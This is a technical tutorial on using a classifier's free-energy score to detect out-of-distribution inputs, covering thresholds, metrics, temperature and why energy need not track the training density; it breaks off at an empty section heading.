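# Energy scores as stand-ins for density: detecting and adapting to distribution shift

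## Energy, density and distribution shift: what the reader needs first

In machine learning, an energy function assigns each input a number, called its energy. Inputs that resemble the training data should get low energies, and unfamiliar inputs high ones. The term comes from statistical physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones. Engineers use energies to flag inputs on which a model's answers deserve little trust, and to adapt a model to new conditions without new labels. Both uses treat energy as a stand-in for probability density, which measures how thickly the training data cluster around an input. In some models the two correspond exactly, but this is not guaranteed for ordinary image classifiers, from which many detectors take their energy.

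### Fog and badgers

A classifier trained on clear photographs of cats, dogs and foxes might, after deployment, receive a photograph of a dog in fog and later one of a badger. Neither looks like the training set. The foggy photograph still belongs to one of the three classes, and a good classifier would label it correctly. No label is correct for the badger, but the classifier will still choose one of the three because its output layer has no other classes.

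The fog is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the classes stay the same. If X is the input and Y is the label, the distribution P(X) changes, but P(Y|X), the chance of each label given the input, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Researchers also create such shifts for testing. ImageNet-C, the test set introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), applies computer-generated fog and other corruptions to ordinary photographs, with a different fog cloud for each image. It is meant for networks trained only on clean images.

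The badger is a case of semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes the model never learned. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this as a change in P(Y) that also changes P(X). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead hold P(X) fixed and let P(Y|X) change. Yang and colleagues' description fits the badger better, because training included no badger photographs, so P(X) has changed and a score that follows P(X) can respond to the change. Usage of "concept shift" also varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) does not distinguish it from semantic shift, while Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reserves it for a change in what a label means, as when one supermarket name belongs to different chains in Chile and the Netherlands.

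Inputs from outside the training distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the rest are in-distribution. If the training images include foxes but no badgers, a badger is near-OOD and hard to detect because it looks much like a fox. A photograph of a house number would be far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) attributes part of the difference to covariate shift, since far-OOD test sets usually differ from the training images in visual style as well as content.

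The two shifts call for different responses. Yang and colleagues want a food classifier to reject a selfie, and a driving system to hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training. But rejecting every image of a dog in fog discards inputs that the model could have learned to handle, for instance by updating itself on the foggy images as they arrive (test-time adaptation). For this reason, *COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that engineers choose architectures and training images to keep predictions the same under mild covariate shift, so a detector that uses those predictions to find the shift works against that choice. This argument applies only to mild shifts. If the fog is thick enough to hide the dog, there is nothing to classify, and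 rejecting the image is sensible.

Even a perfect density estimate would not be enough to choose a response, because dogs in fog and badgers were both rare in training and would both get low density.

### From energy to density

An energy-based model turns an energy function E(x) into a density by way of the Gibbs form, also called the Boltzmann distribution:

p(x) = exp(-E(x)) / Z

The exponential exp(-E(x)) is always positive, and it is larger when the energy E(x) is lower. The partition function Z is the integral of exp(-E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to one. If the only possible inputs are A, B and C, with energies 0, 1 and 3, the integral becomes a sum, and Z = 1 + 0.368 + 0.050 = 1.418.

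| Point | Energy | exp(-E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.705 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.259 |
| C | 3 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

For images, the same sum is infeasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and if each can take 256 levels, there are about 10^7,398 possible images. Z also changes whenever training updates the model's parameters, as Pham (2026) points out in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, so even an exact value would be out of date after one step.

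Much can be done without it. Dividing one density by another cancels Z:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(E(b) - E(a))

A is therefore exp(3), or about 20, times as probable as C, and calculating this ratio doesn't require Z. Adding 5 to all three energies leaves the probabilities unchanged, because Z shrinks by the same factor as the numerators. For the same reason, an energy has no meaning outside its own model. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes energies as measured in arbitrary units. If a second model gives all three points an energy of 5, each has probability 1/3, far above the 0.035 that the first model gives C at the lower energy of 3.

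Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = -E(x) - log Z. Within one model, flagging every input whose energy exceeds a threshold is therefore the same as flagging every input whose density falls below a corresponding threshold. This equivalence is the whole justification for reading energy as density, and it concerns the model's density. Any E with finite Z defines a density, but LeCun and colleagues note that whether it is the density of the training data depends on how E was estimated.

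### Training: push down, pull up

The model is usually trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the training data as probable as possible under the model. For one training input x, this means minimizing -log p(x) = E(x) + log Z. Computing log Z requires an intractable integral, but its gradient is the average gradient of -E over inputs sampled from the model. Training therefore lowers the energy at data points and raises it at points sampled from the model.

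Suppose half the training data in the three-point space falls on A and half on B. If the three energies can move freely, one step of size 1 changes each point's energy by the model's probability for that point minus the point's share of the data, so A rises by 0.205, B falls by 0.241 and C rises by 0.035. A's energy rises even though A is in the data, because the model had been giving it too much probability. After the step, A has probability 0.61 and B has 0.35, which is closer to the even split. Once the model's samples match the data, the two forces cancel and the energies stop changing.

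Drawing the samples is the expensive part. A common method, Langevin sampling, starts somewhere in the input space and takes small steps downhill in energy, adding random noise to each:

x_new = x - η × (gradient of E at x) + √(2η) × noise

Here η is the step size and the noise comes from a standard normal distribution. Take a single variable with E(x) = x²/2, whose density is a bell curve, and set η to 0.1. From x = 2 the gradient is 2, so the walk moves to 1.8 plus a random amount with standard deviation 0.45. The noise keeps the walk from settling at the bottom of a valley in E and lets it visit points roughly in proportion to their density. The match becomes exact as the steps shrink and their number grows. The update doesn't need Z, because Z is the same for every x and its gradient with respect to x is therefore zero. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes how the same update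 can generate new images from the trained model, with its parameters fixed.

Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence, published in 2002, reduces the computation by starting each walk at a training example and stopping after a few steps. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, explain that such short walks stay near the data, so they seldom reach distant regions that the model wrongly gives low energy, and training seldom corrects those errors. An unfamiliar input in such a region would pass as typical. *Energy Discrepancies* (2023) reports that short walks produce malformed energy functions even in relatively simple models. It adds that if real photographs occupy only a thin surface within the space of all pixel combinations, they have no density there in the strict sense, so no energy function can match their distribution exactly.

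If training only lowers energies and never raises any, a flexible model can reach the minimum by giving every input the same low energy, which LeCun and colleagues call a collapsed solution. All inputs are then equally probable, so the energy is useless for telling a badger from a dog. Some architectures avoid this because lowering one energy automatically raises others. In regression with squared error, for example, the energy is the squared distance from the prediction, so it can be zero at only one answer. Pham describes the opposite failure, in which a maximum-likelihood model with no limit on its flexibility would put all its probability on the training examples. Used as a detector, it would flag every new photograph, including those of familiar animals.

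Energy functions entered the field through models of memory. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns as low points of an energy function and restores a damaged pattern by moving to states of lower energy. A year later, by Pham's account, Hopfield and colleagues were removing false memories by raising the energy of states the network settled into on its own. The Boltzmann machine of Ackley and colleagues (1985) defined a probability distribution from such an energy and learned by comparing statistics of the data with those of the model. The 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues described classifiers, regression and sequence models in a single framework, in which a model needs energies but doesn't have to turn them into probabilities. It also described how a face detector can compare the energy of the label "face" with a threshold, which requires it to learn energies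 that rise as an image looks less like a face. Later researchers used neural networks as energy functions for images, text and graphs. Dai and Du now treat diffusion models, autoregressive models and planning as energy-based models that differ in their energy, sampling and learning method.

### What a classifier outputs

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit and written f_k(x) for class k. Suppose a photograph gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each (7.39, 2.72 and 1) and dividing by the total, 11.11, which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest, 0.665, is the maximum softmax probability, the standard baseline score for detection. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 before the softmax flattens the probabilities to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

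Softmax also has the Gibbs form, with each label's energy equal to minus its logit. Its partition function is easy to compute because it sums over only three labels for one fixed photograph. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Here it is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox. If it shows a cat, a gradient descent step on the loss raises the cat logit in proportion to 0.335 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090.

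These forces add up to zero, and the loss does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities and the same loss as 2, 1 and 0. The free energy of a classifier, which most energy-based detectors use, does depend on that level. Contrastive divergence compares inputs with one another, drawing sample inputs and raising their energy, whereas ordinary classifier training with cross-entropy only compares labels for the same photograph. The level of the logits may still follow the density of the photographs, but this has to be tested.

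### Two ways to grade a detector

If a high score means "typical", a detector accepts inputs that score above a threshold and flags the rest. Valdenegro-Toro's notes use the opposite convention, so readers need to check the signs before comparing formulas.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. For example, with 20 new in-distribution photographs of cats, dogs and foxes, the threshold goes just above the lowest score, so that 19 pass. If 3 of 10 badger photographs also pass, FPR95 is 30%.

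AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. It also equals the area under the curve that plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Suppose three in-distribution photographs score 9, 7 and 4, and two OOD photographs of badgers score 6 and 2. Of the six possible pairs, only 4 against 6 is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Wang and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested it against six other image collections. Using the maximum softmax probability as the score gave an average AUROC of 93.4%.

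A detector can have a high AUROC and a very poor FPR95. Suppose a tenth of the familiar photographs score below every badger and the rest score above all the badgers. AUROC is 0.90, but accepting 95% of the familiar photographs requires a threshold below every badger, so FPR95 is 100%.

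## Computing an energy score from a classifier and setting a threshold

The energy score uses the overall level of a classifier's logits, which softmax removes. An engineer can compute the score from any trained classifier with one line of code and no retraining. Deciding which scores are too low also requires a set of familiar inputs.

### From logits to free energy

An energy-based model can assign energies to pairs, each made up of an input x and a label y. For a classifier, let the energy of a pair be minus the logit of that label:

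E(x, y) = -f_y(x)

The Gibbs form turns these energies into a density over pairs, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, where Z now covers every image with every label. The density of the image alone is the sum over its possible labels:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

Since p(x) is also exp(-E(x)) / Z, comparing the numerators gives the free energy of the classifier:

E(x) = -log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The operation on the right, without the minus sign, is called log-sum-exp. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 11.11, and the logarithm of that is 2.41. The energy is therefore -2.41 and the energy score is 2.41. With logits of 12, 11 and 10, the score would be 12.41, although the class probabilities would be the same.

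Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula, so the classifier's predictions are unchanged. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues set out this derivation in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) and used it to train one network as both a classifier and a density model. Liu, Owens and colleagues reached the same formula through statistical physics in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). In physics, a system's free energy is minus the temperature times the logarithm of its partition function, which here is the softmax denominator. Liu and colleagues applied the formula to classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy, whose p(x) need not resemble the density of the training photographs.

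### Setting the threshold

The work before deployment consists of scoring a set of held-out in-distribution inputs and finding the 5th percentile of their scores. With 1,000 held-out photographs, that is the 50th lowest score. The detector then handles each new input in three steps:

1. Run the input through the classifier once and keep the logits.
2. Compute the energy score, -E(x), as the log-sum-exp of the logits.
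3. Flag the input if its score is below the threshold, and otherwise accept the classifier's label.

Library functions for log-sum-exp subtract the largest logit before exponentiating and add it back at the end. This matters in half-precision arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504 and the exponential of 12 overflows.

The threshold should come from held-out photographs because the network has fitted its training images and usually gives them larger logits. A threshold taken from the training images would be too high, and the detector would flag more than 5% of new familiar photographs. The engineer also has to recompute the threshold after any retraining, because the energies change.

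Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn the same comparison into a p-value. If n is the number of held-out inputs, the p-value of a new input is:

(1 + number of held-out scores at or below its score) / (n + 1)

A badger photograph that scores above only 3 of 1,000 held-out photographs gets a p-value of 4/1,001, or about 0.004. An engineer who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of familiar inputs on average, whatever score they use.

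That average is over all possible held-out sets. For any one set, the true rejection rate is a random draw from a Beta distribution. With 100 held-out photographs, the rate averages just under 5%, but it exceeds 8% for about one set in eleven. With 1,000 photographs, its standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) shows how to choose a more cautious threshold that keeps the rejection rate within its limit with a stated probability. For 95% certainty that the detector flags no more than 5% of familiar inputs, the threshold is the 39th lowest of 1,000 scores instead of the 50th.

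These guarantees hold only while familiar inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out set. If fog lowers the scores of dog photographs, the detector will flag more than 5% of them. The guarantees also don't cover how many badgers the detector flags. A detector that scored inputs at random would still flag 5% of familiar photographs, but it would flag only 5% of badgers.

Verdicts near the threshold are the most likely to change if the engineer collects a different reference set. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures how much the score of a detector fitted on a reference set would vary across such sets. If that variation has standard deviation s, the probability that the verdict flips is about Φ(-|score - threshold| / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The verdict on an input one standard deviation from the threshold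 would flip about 16% of the time. With a frozen classifier, a different reference set changes only the threshold, but if the engineer fits a new last layer on the reference set, as Lee and Kang did, the energy score changes too.

### Two sign conventions

Papers and code differ on the sign of the energy. Liu and colleagues define E(x) as above, so typical inputs have low energy, and they apply the threshold to -E(x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses the same definition but takes E(x) itself as the score, so a high score indicates an OOD input. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) drops the minus sign and still calls the result energy, so typical inputs have high energy.

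Two Python libraries also use opposite signs. The function in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.energy* returns the value with the minus sign, which is high for outliers, although its documentation calls this the negative energy. The detectors library returns the value without the minus sign. Using the wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.92 into 0.08. Running the function on the logits (10, 2, 1) and then (5, -3, -4) shows which sign it uses. If the first result is larger, a high score means the input is typical.

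### What softmax confidence leaves out

Suppose the cat, dog and fox classifier gives those logits to a clear photograph of a cat and to a photograph of a badger.

| Photograph | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | -10.0 | 10.0 |
| Badger | 5, -3, -4 | 0.9995 | -5.0 | 5.0 |

In both photographs, the cat logit is 8 higher than the dog logit and 9 higher than the fox logit. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the classifier gives both photographs the same probability of showing a cat, and no threshold on that probability can separate them. An energy-score threshold of 7 accepts the cat and flags the badger.

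The two scores are connected by a short identity. Write m(x) for the largest logit. The largest softmax probability is exp(m(x)) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and taking logarithms gives:

log max p(y|x) = m(x) - log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = m(x) + E(x)

For the cat this is 10 - 10.0005, or -0.0005, the logarithm of 0.9995. Liu and colleagues argue from this identity that softmax confidence is a biased score. Familiar inputs tend to have a large m(x) and a low E(x), so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels when the two terms are added.

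Their real example compares two inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while an image from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, had 0.99 and 7.11. This example is less decisive than the invented one because softmax still ranks the CIFAR-10 image higher. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so a wider gap doesn't by itself improve either metric. The pair shows that softmax squeezes confident inputs into a tiny range near 1, where small fluctuations can reverse their order.

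Energy can also rank two inputs in the wrong order when softmax confidence ranks them correctly. Suppose a classifier gives a cat logits of 7, 0 and 0 and a badger logits of 6, 6 and 6. Softmax confidence is 0.998 for the cat and 0.33 for the badger, but the energy score is 7.00 for the cat and 6 + log 3, or 7.10, for the badger.

### The maximum logit

Rearranging the identity explains this failure:

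-E(x) = m(x) - log max p(y|x)

The energy score is the largest logit plus an uncertainty term, which is close to zero when one class dominates and reaches log K when all K classes tie. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) states that the energy score lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K. Log K is about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. In the house-number example, the uncertainty term is at most about 0.01, so the largest logits were about 11.19 and 7.10 and would have separated the two images just as well.

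The largest logit can also be used on its own as a detector. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of similar classes. A photograph of a dog might get a logit of 10 for each of two breeds that look alike. Softmax confidence drops to about 0.5 because the breed is hard to determine, even though the animal is familiar. The largest logit stays at 10 and the energy score is 10.69, so neither drops because of the similar breeds.

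Using the maximum logit instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 41.3% to 35.8% on ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, and from 53.0% to 36.6% on Places365, a collection of scenes. These averages include some computer-generated noise images. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%.

Whether the uncertainty bonus helps depends on the network. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, note that the smaller logits raise the energy score and lower softmax confidence but don't affect the maximum logit. In their ImageNet tests, softmax confidence had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d, energy had the lowest on MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit had the lowest on Swin Transformer. Energy accepted 86.1% of the OOD images on ResNet-50d and 64.3%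 on MobileNetV3, compared with 77.8% and 75.0% for softmax confidence. The identity is the same for all three networks, so it isn't enough on its own to choose a score.

### Temperature

The general formula has a temperature T, which the derivation above set to 1:

E(x) = -T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) / T)

As T approaches zero, so does the uncertainty bonus, and the energy score approaches the maximum logit. At T = 0.5, the badger with logits of 6, 6 and 6 scores 6.55 and the cat with logits of 7, 0 and 0 scores 7.00, so the cat correctly scores higher.

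For large T, the energy score is approximately:

T log K + mean of the logits + (variance of the logits) / (2T)

The term T log K is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The variance of the logits is large when one class stands out, but at T = 1,000 it adds only 0.008 to the score of the cat with logits of 10, 2 and 1. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the mean logit, which is 4.33 for this cat and 6 for the undecided badger. The badger therefore scores higher at T = 1,000, although at T = 1 the cat scores 10.0 and the badger 7.10.

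The mean logit is a poor detector because training makes it nearly the same for every input. For any one input, the gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the last layer's class weights. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, pulls that sum towards zero.

The example of the cat and the badger with equal leads could hardly occur in a network trained this way, because their mean logits differ by 5. If the mean logit is exactly zero for every input, the full set of softmax probabilities determines the logits, and the energy score equals minus the average of log p(y|x) over the classes. The maximum softmax probability then loses information mainly by leaving out how small the other classes' probabilities are, which affects the energy score.

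Liu and colleagues tested temperatures T from 1 to 1,000 on their CIFAR-10 network and found that FPR95 rose with T. They recommended T = 1, which needs no tuning and is the default in both libraries. Tuning T properly would require OOD examples, which may not resemble the inputs seen after deployment.

Other values of T have been used in other settings. In a test of intent classification on short texts, *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found that values between 0.5 and 1 did relatively well. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport* used a large T to widen the gap between familiar and OOD inputs, but its network was trained with outliers, which changes the distribution of the logits.

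The temperature T appears twice in the formula, as a divisor inside the exponential and as a multiplier in front. When T is fixed, the multiplier scales every score equally and cannot change their ranking, but it matters when T varies between inputs. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) use a learned temperature in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*. They found that the multiplier hurts detection and removed it.

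### The 2020 test on frozen classifiers

Liu and colleagues compared the scores using WideResNet, a convolutional image network, trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They left the trained weights unchanged and tested each network on six OOD collections: Textures, the SVHN house numbers, and four sets of scene photographs (Places365, iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN).

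The comparison included softmax confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN applies a temperature to the softmax and slightly alters each input. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's internal features lie from the average features of each class, allowing for their spread. The table gives percentages averaged over the six collections.

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
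|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| ODIN | 35.71 | 91.09 | 74.64 | 77.43 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.08 | 93.27 | 54.04 | 84.12 |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the energy score wrongly accepted fewer images than softmax confidence on all six collections. This error rate, called FPR95, was 18 points lower on average. The average AUROC was only one point higher, and softmax confidence had the higher AUROC on Textures (88.50 against 85.22) and SVHN (91.89 against 90.96). On Textures, energy therefore accepted fewer images at the 95% threshold but separated them from CIFAR-10 images less well across all thresholds.

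About three quarters of the total improvement on CIFAR-100 came from cropped LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 66.54% with softmax confidence to 35.32% with energy. Across the other five OOD datasets, the average fell only from 83.2% to 81.3%, and energy did slightly worse than softmax confidence on SVHN. Even with energy, almost three quarters of all OOD images were misclassified as in-distribution.

The Mahalanobis detector had the best AUROC on both networks and a much lower FPR95 on CIFAR-100. Its advantage varied by collection. With the CIFAR-10 network, it accepted 15.00% of the Textures images, compared with 52.79% for the energy score, but on cropped LSUN it accepted 39.22%, compared with 8.26% for the energy score. The Mahalanobis detector uses the network's features instead of its logits, so unsurprisingly it fails on different images. Liu and colleagues point out that it has settings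 to tune, sometimes with additional data, while the energy score has none.

The evidence for the energy score was narrow. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), referees asked about architectures other than WideResNet, training sets other than CIFAR and the missing standard deviations. The final paper added a network trained on SVHN, on which energy lowered the average FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83%, but it still tested only one architecture. The quality of the classifier can matter more than the choice between logit scores. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) used better-trained WideResNets and reached an average AUROC of 95.1% on CIFAR-10 with the maximum logit, compared with 91.9% for Liu and colleagues' energy score. Energy has also not outperformed softmax confidence in every later test. *BootOOD* (2025) reports a far-OOD FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of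 40.56% for energy and 31.43% for softmax confidence.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network to model the density of CIFAR-10 images along with their labels. Its log p(x) ranks inputs exactly as its energy score does, so one referee was puzzled that this log p(x) reached an AUROC of only 0.67 on SVHN, while the energy score of Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached 0.91.

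## Checking whether the energy score can be read as a density

Liu and colleagues wrote that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". If so, a low score would mean that the training set held few images like the one in question. Their argument has three steps:

1. The logits define a density over images and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.
2. Summing over the labels gives p(x) = exp(-E(x)) / Z, so the energy ranks images exactly as p(x) does.
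3. Training makes this p(x) resemble the density of the training images.

Steps 1 and 2 are a definition and some algebra. They hold whenever Z is finite, even for a network with random weights, whose p(x) has nothing to do with any data. The claim therefore depends on what training does to p(x), and cross-entropy does not constrain p(x).

### Same predictions, any energy

Take a trained classifier and any function g(x) of the image, and add g(x) to all the logits. The class probabilities stay the same, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and the denominator of the softmax:

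exp(f_k(x) + g(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x) + g(x)) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Cross-entropy depends only on these probabilities, so it stays the same too. The energy does not:

E_new(x) = -log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) + g(x)) = E(x) - g(x)

In the earlier example, a cat and a badger with the same class probabilities had energy scores of 10 and 5. A second network that adds 6 to each of the badger's logits and leaves the cat's unchanged gives the badger a score of 11, above the cat's 10. Both networks make the same predictions with the same confidence on every image, so no labelled training set could provide a reason to prefer one over the other.

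For any density q(x), adding g(x) = E(x) + log q(x) to every logit gives a classifier with energy -log q(x), so its p(x) is exactly q(x). Here q could be the density of the training photographs or of completely different images.

*Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) proves in Theorem A.1 that the energy score does not necessarily reflect the negative log probability of the input. Yixuan Li also co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the original claim. The proof multiplies p(x, y) and p(x) by the same positive function φ(x). This leaves p(y|x) unchanged, but the energy becomes -log[p(x)φ(x)], so log φ(x) corresponds to g(x). The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a particular network's energy may still follow the density.

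Grathwohl and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that shifting all of an image's logits by the same amount changes log p(x) but not the predictions, and treated this as a spare degree of freedom that further training could use. In 2020 a NeurIPS referee objected that unnormalised energies would be valid only if the logits were "self-normalized", meaning that each is already a log score. That score would have to be log p(x, y), because if it were log p(y|x), the exponentials would sum to one and every image would have an energy of zero.

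In practice, weight decay largely determines g(x), the amount that can be added to every logit without changing the class probabilities, by pulling the mean logit towards the same value for every image. This choice of g(x) is unrelated to density. If the mean is exactly zero, two photographs with the same class probabilities get the same energy, even if one resembles thousands of training images and the other resembles none.

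### A case with a known density

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, constructed an example in which the true density is known. Suppose the input is a single number x and there are two equally common classes, each with a bell-curve distribution of variance 1, centred at 2 and -2. One set of logits that gives the correct class probabilities is quadratic:

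f_k(x) = -(x - μ_k)² / 2

With logits -(x - μ_k)²/2, where μ_k is the centre of class k, the energy score equals the log of the true density plus a constant. Expanding the square produces a term -x²/2 that is the same for both classes. Dropping this term leaves linear logits, f_k(x) = μ_k x - μ_k²/2, which give the same class probabilities but raise the energy score by g(x) = x²/2.

| x | Probability of the class at 2 | Energy score, quadratic logits | Energy score, linear logits |
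|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | -1.31 | -1.31 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.0000 | -4.50 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | -32.00 | 18.00 |

A point at x = 10 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class centre, so it would almost never occur in the data. The quadratic logits give it by far the lowest score in the table, but the linear logits give it the highest. A neural network's logits are also linear in the features that its earlier layers compute, so a class's logit grows without limit as the features move further in that class's direction, including into regions that no training image reached.

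Linear logits also break step 1 of the argument. Here exp(2x - 2) grows without limit as x increases, so its integral over all x is infinite. Z is therefore infinite, and no density exists. The same happens for any linear last layer if Z is an integral over all feature vectors. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Domain Adaptation*, note that energies can be turned into probabilities only if Z converges. For images stored as pixels, Z is finite because each pixel has a limited range and the number of possible images is finite. The network's p(x) is then a valid density over images, though not necessarily that of the training set.

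### Why the score often works anyway

The energy score still beat softmax confidence on most of the collections that Liu and colleagues tested. They attributed this to the way cross-entropy training changes the energy. For one image with label y, the loss is:

L = E(x, y) - E(x)

Lowering the loss pushes down the energy of the correct pair, E(x, y), but the second term on its own pushes up the free energy E(x). The net effect has to be calculated.

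Consider one gradient step of small size η taken directly on the logits of a training image. It raises the logit of the correct class by η(1 - p_y) and lowers each other logit by ηp_k, where p_k is the probability that the classifier gives class k. Raising logit k by a small amount lowers the energy by p_k times that amount. Multiplying and adding gives:

change in E ≈ -η p_y (1 - p_y) + η Σ_(k≠y) p_k² = -η (p_y - Σ_k p_k²)

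Suppose the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The squares of these probabilities sum to 0.54. If the photograph shows a cat, the energy changes by -η(0.7 - 0.54) = -0.16η, so it falls. If the photograph shows a dog, the energy changes by -η(0.2 - 0.54) = 0.34η, so it rises.

The step never raises the energy of a correctly classified image, because the sum of the squared probabilities is at most p_y when p_y is the largest probability. The two are equal only when all the classes tie. The energy of a misclassified image can rise or fall. For example, if the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the label is the second class, the energy falls by 0.005η. The step never changes the mean logit, so it lowers the energy only when it spreads the logits further apart.

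The fall in energy also depends on the classifier being right more often than its probabilities imply. If it gave a set of images probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the images were cats, dogs and foxes in those proportions, the average change in energy, in units of η, would be 0.7 × (-0.16) + 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0. Large networks usually end up fitting nearly every training label, so most of their steps lower the energy of the training images.

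Xie and colleagues derived the same expression differently. For a network with a single linear layer, they showed that the inner product of the gradients of the loss and the free energy is (p_y - Σ_k p_k²) times the squared length of the input. This product is positive whenever the network classifies the image correctly, and they proved that a gradient step of any size then lowers the image's energy. Their theorem for deep networks is weaker. It assumes that the inner product exceeds some positive number for each training image, and concludes that a small enough step lowers the energy. This assumption has to be checked by measurement for each network.

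None of this raises the energy of unfamiliar images, because cross-entropy, unlike maximum likelihood, has no term that does so. Unfamiliar images change only because they share weights with the training images. If a step on a training image changes only the weights of the last layer, the same calculation gives the effect on some other image:

change in E(x') ≈ -η (p'_y - Σ_k p_k p'_k) (z · z')

Here z and z' are the feature vectors of the two images, p' holds the other image's class probabilities, and y is still the label of the training image. The product z · z' measures how much the images' features overlap. If features are scaled to length 1, the energy of a badger image with the same class probabilities as the cat photograph above and an overlap of 0.8 with it falls 80% as much as the cat's, while the energy of a house number image with no overlap doesn't change.

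This accounts for much of the pattern in the tests. Images with few of the features learned from the training classes keep high energies, while a badger that looks like a cat gets a low energy, as cats do. The energy mostly tracks the strength of the evidence for a known class. To be read as a density, it would also have to track how often images occur. If one breed of cat appears ten times as often as another, the energies of its photographs should on average be lower by log 10, or about 2.3. Cross-entropy training doesn't require this. Repeated images get more training steps, but each step lowers the energy by less as p_y approaches one.

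Xie and colleagues looked for the resulting gap on VisDA-2017, which has computer renderings of objects for training and real photographs as the target. Energies were considerably higher on the photographs. They also trained a network on half of the renderings and found no such gap between the two halves. The gap therefore reflected the change from renderings to photographs, not memorisation of individual images, although a random split probably put views of the same object in both halves. They then used the gap to choose which photographs to label and to align the two domains.

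### Training the network as a density over pixels

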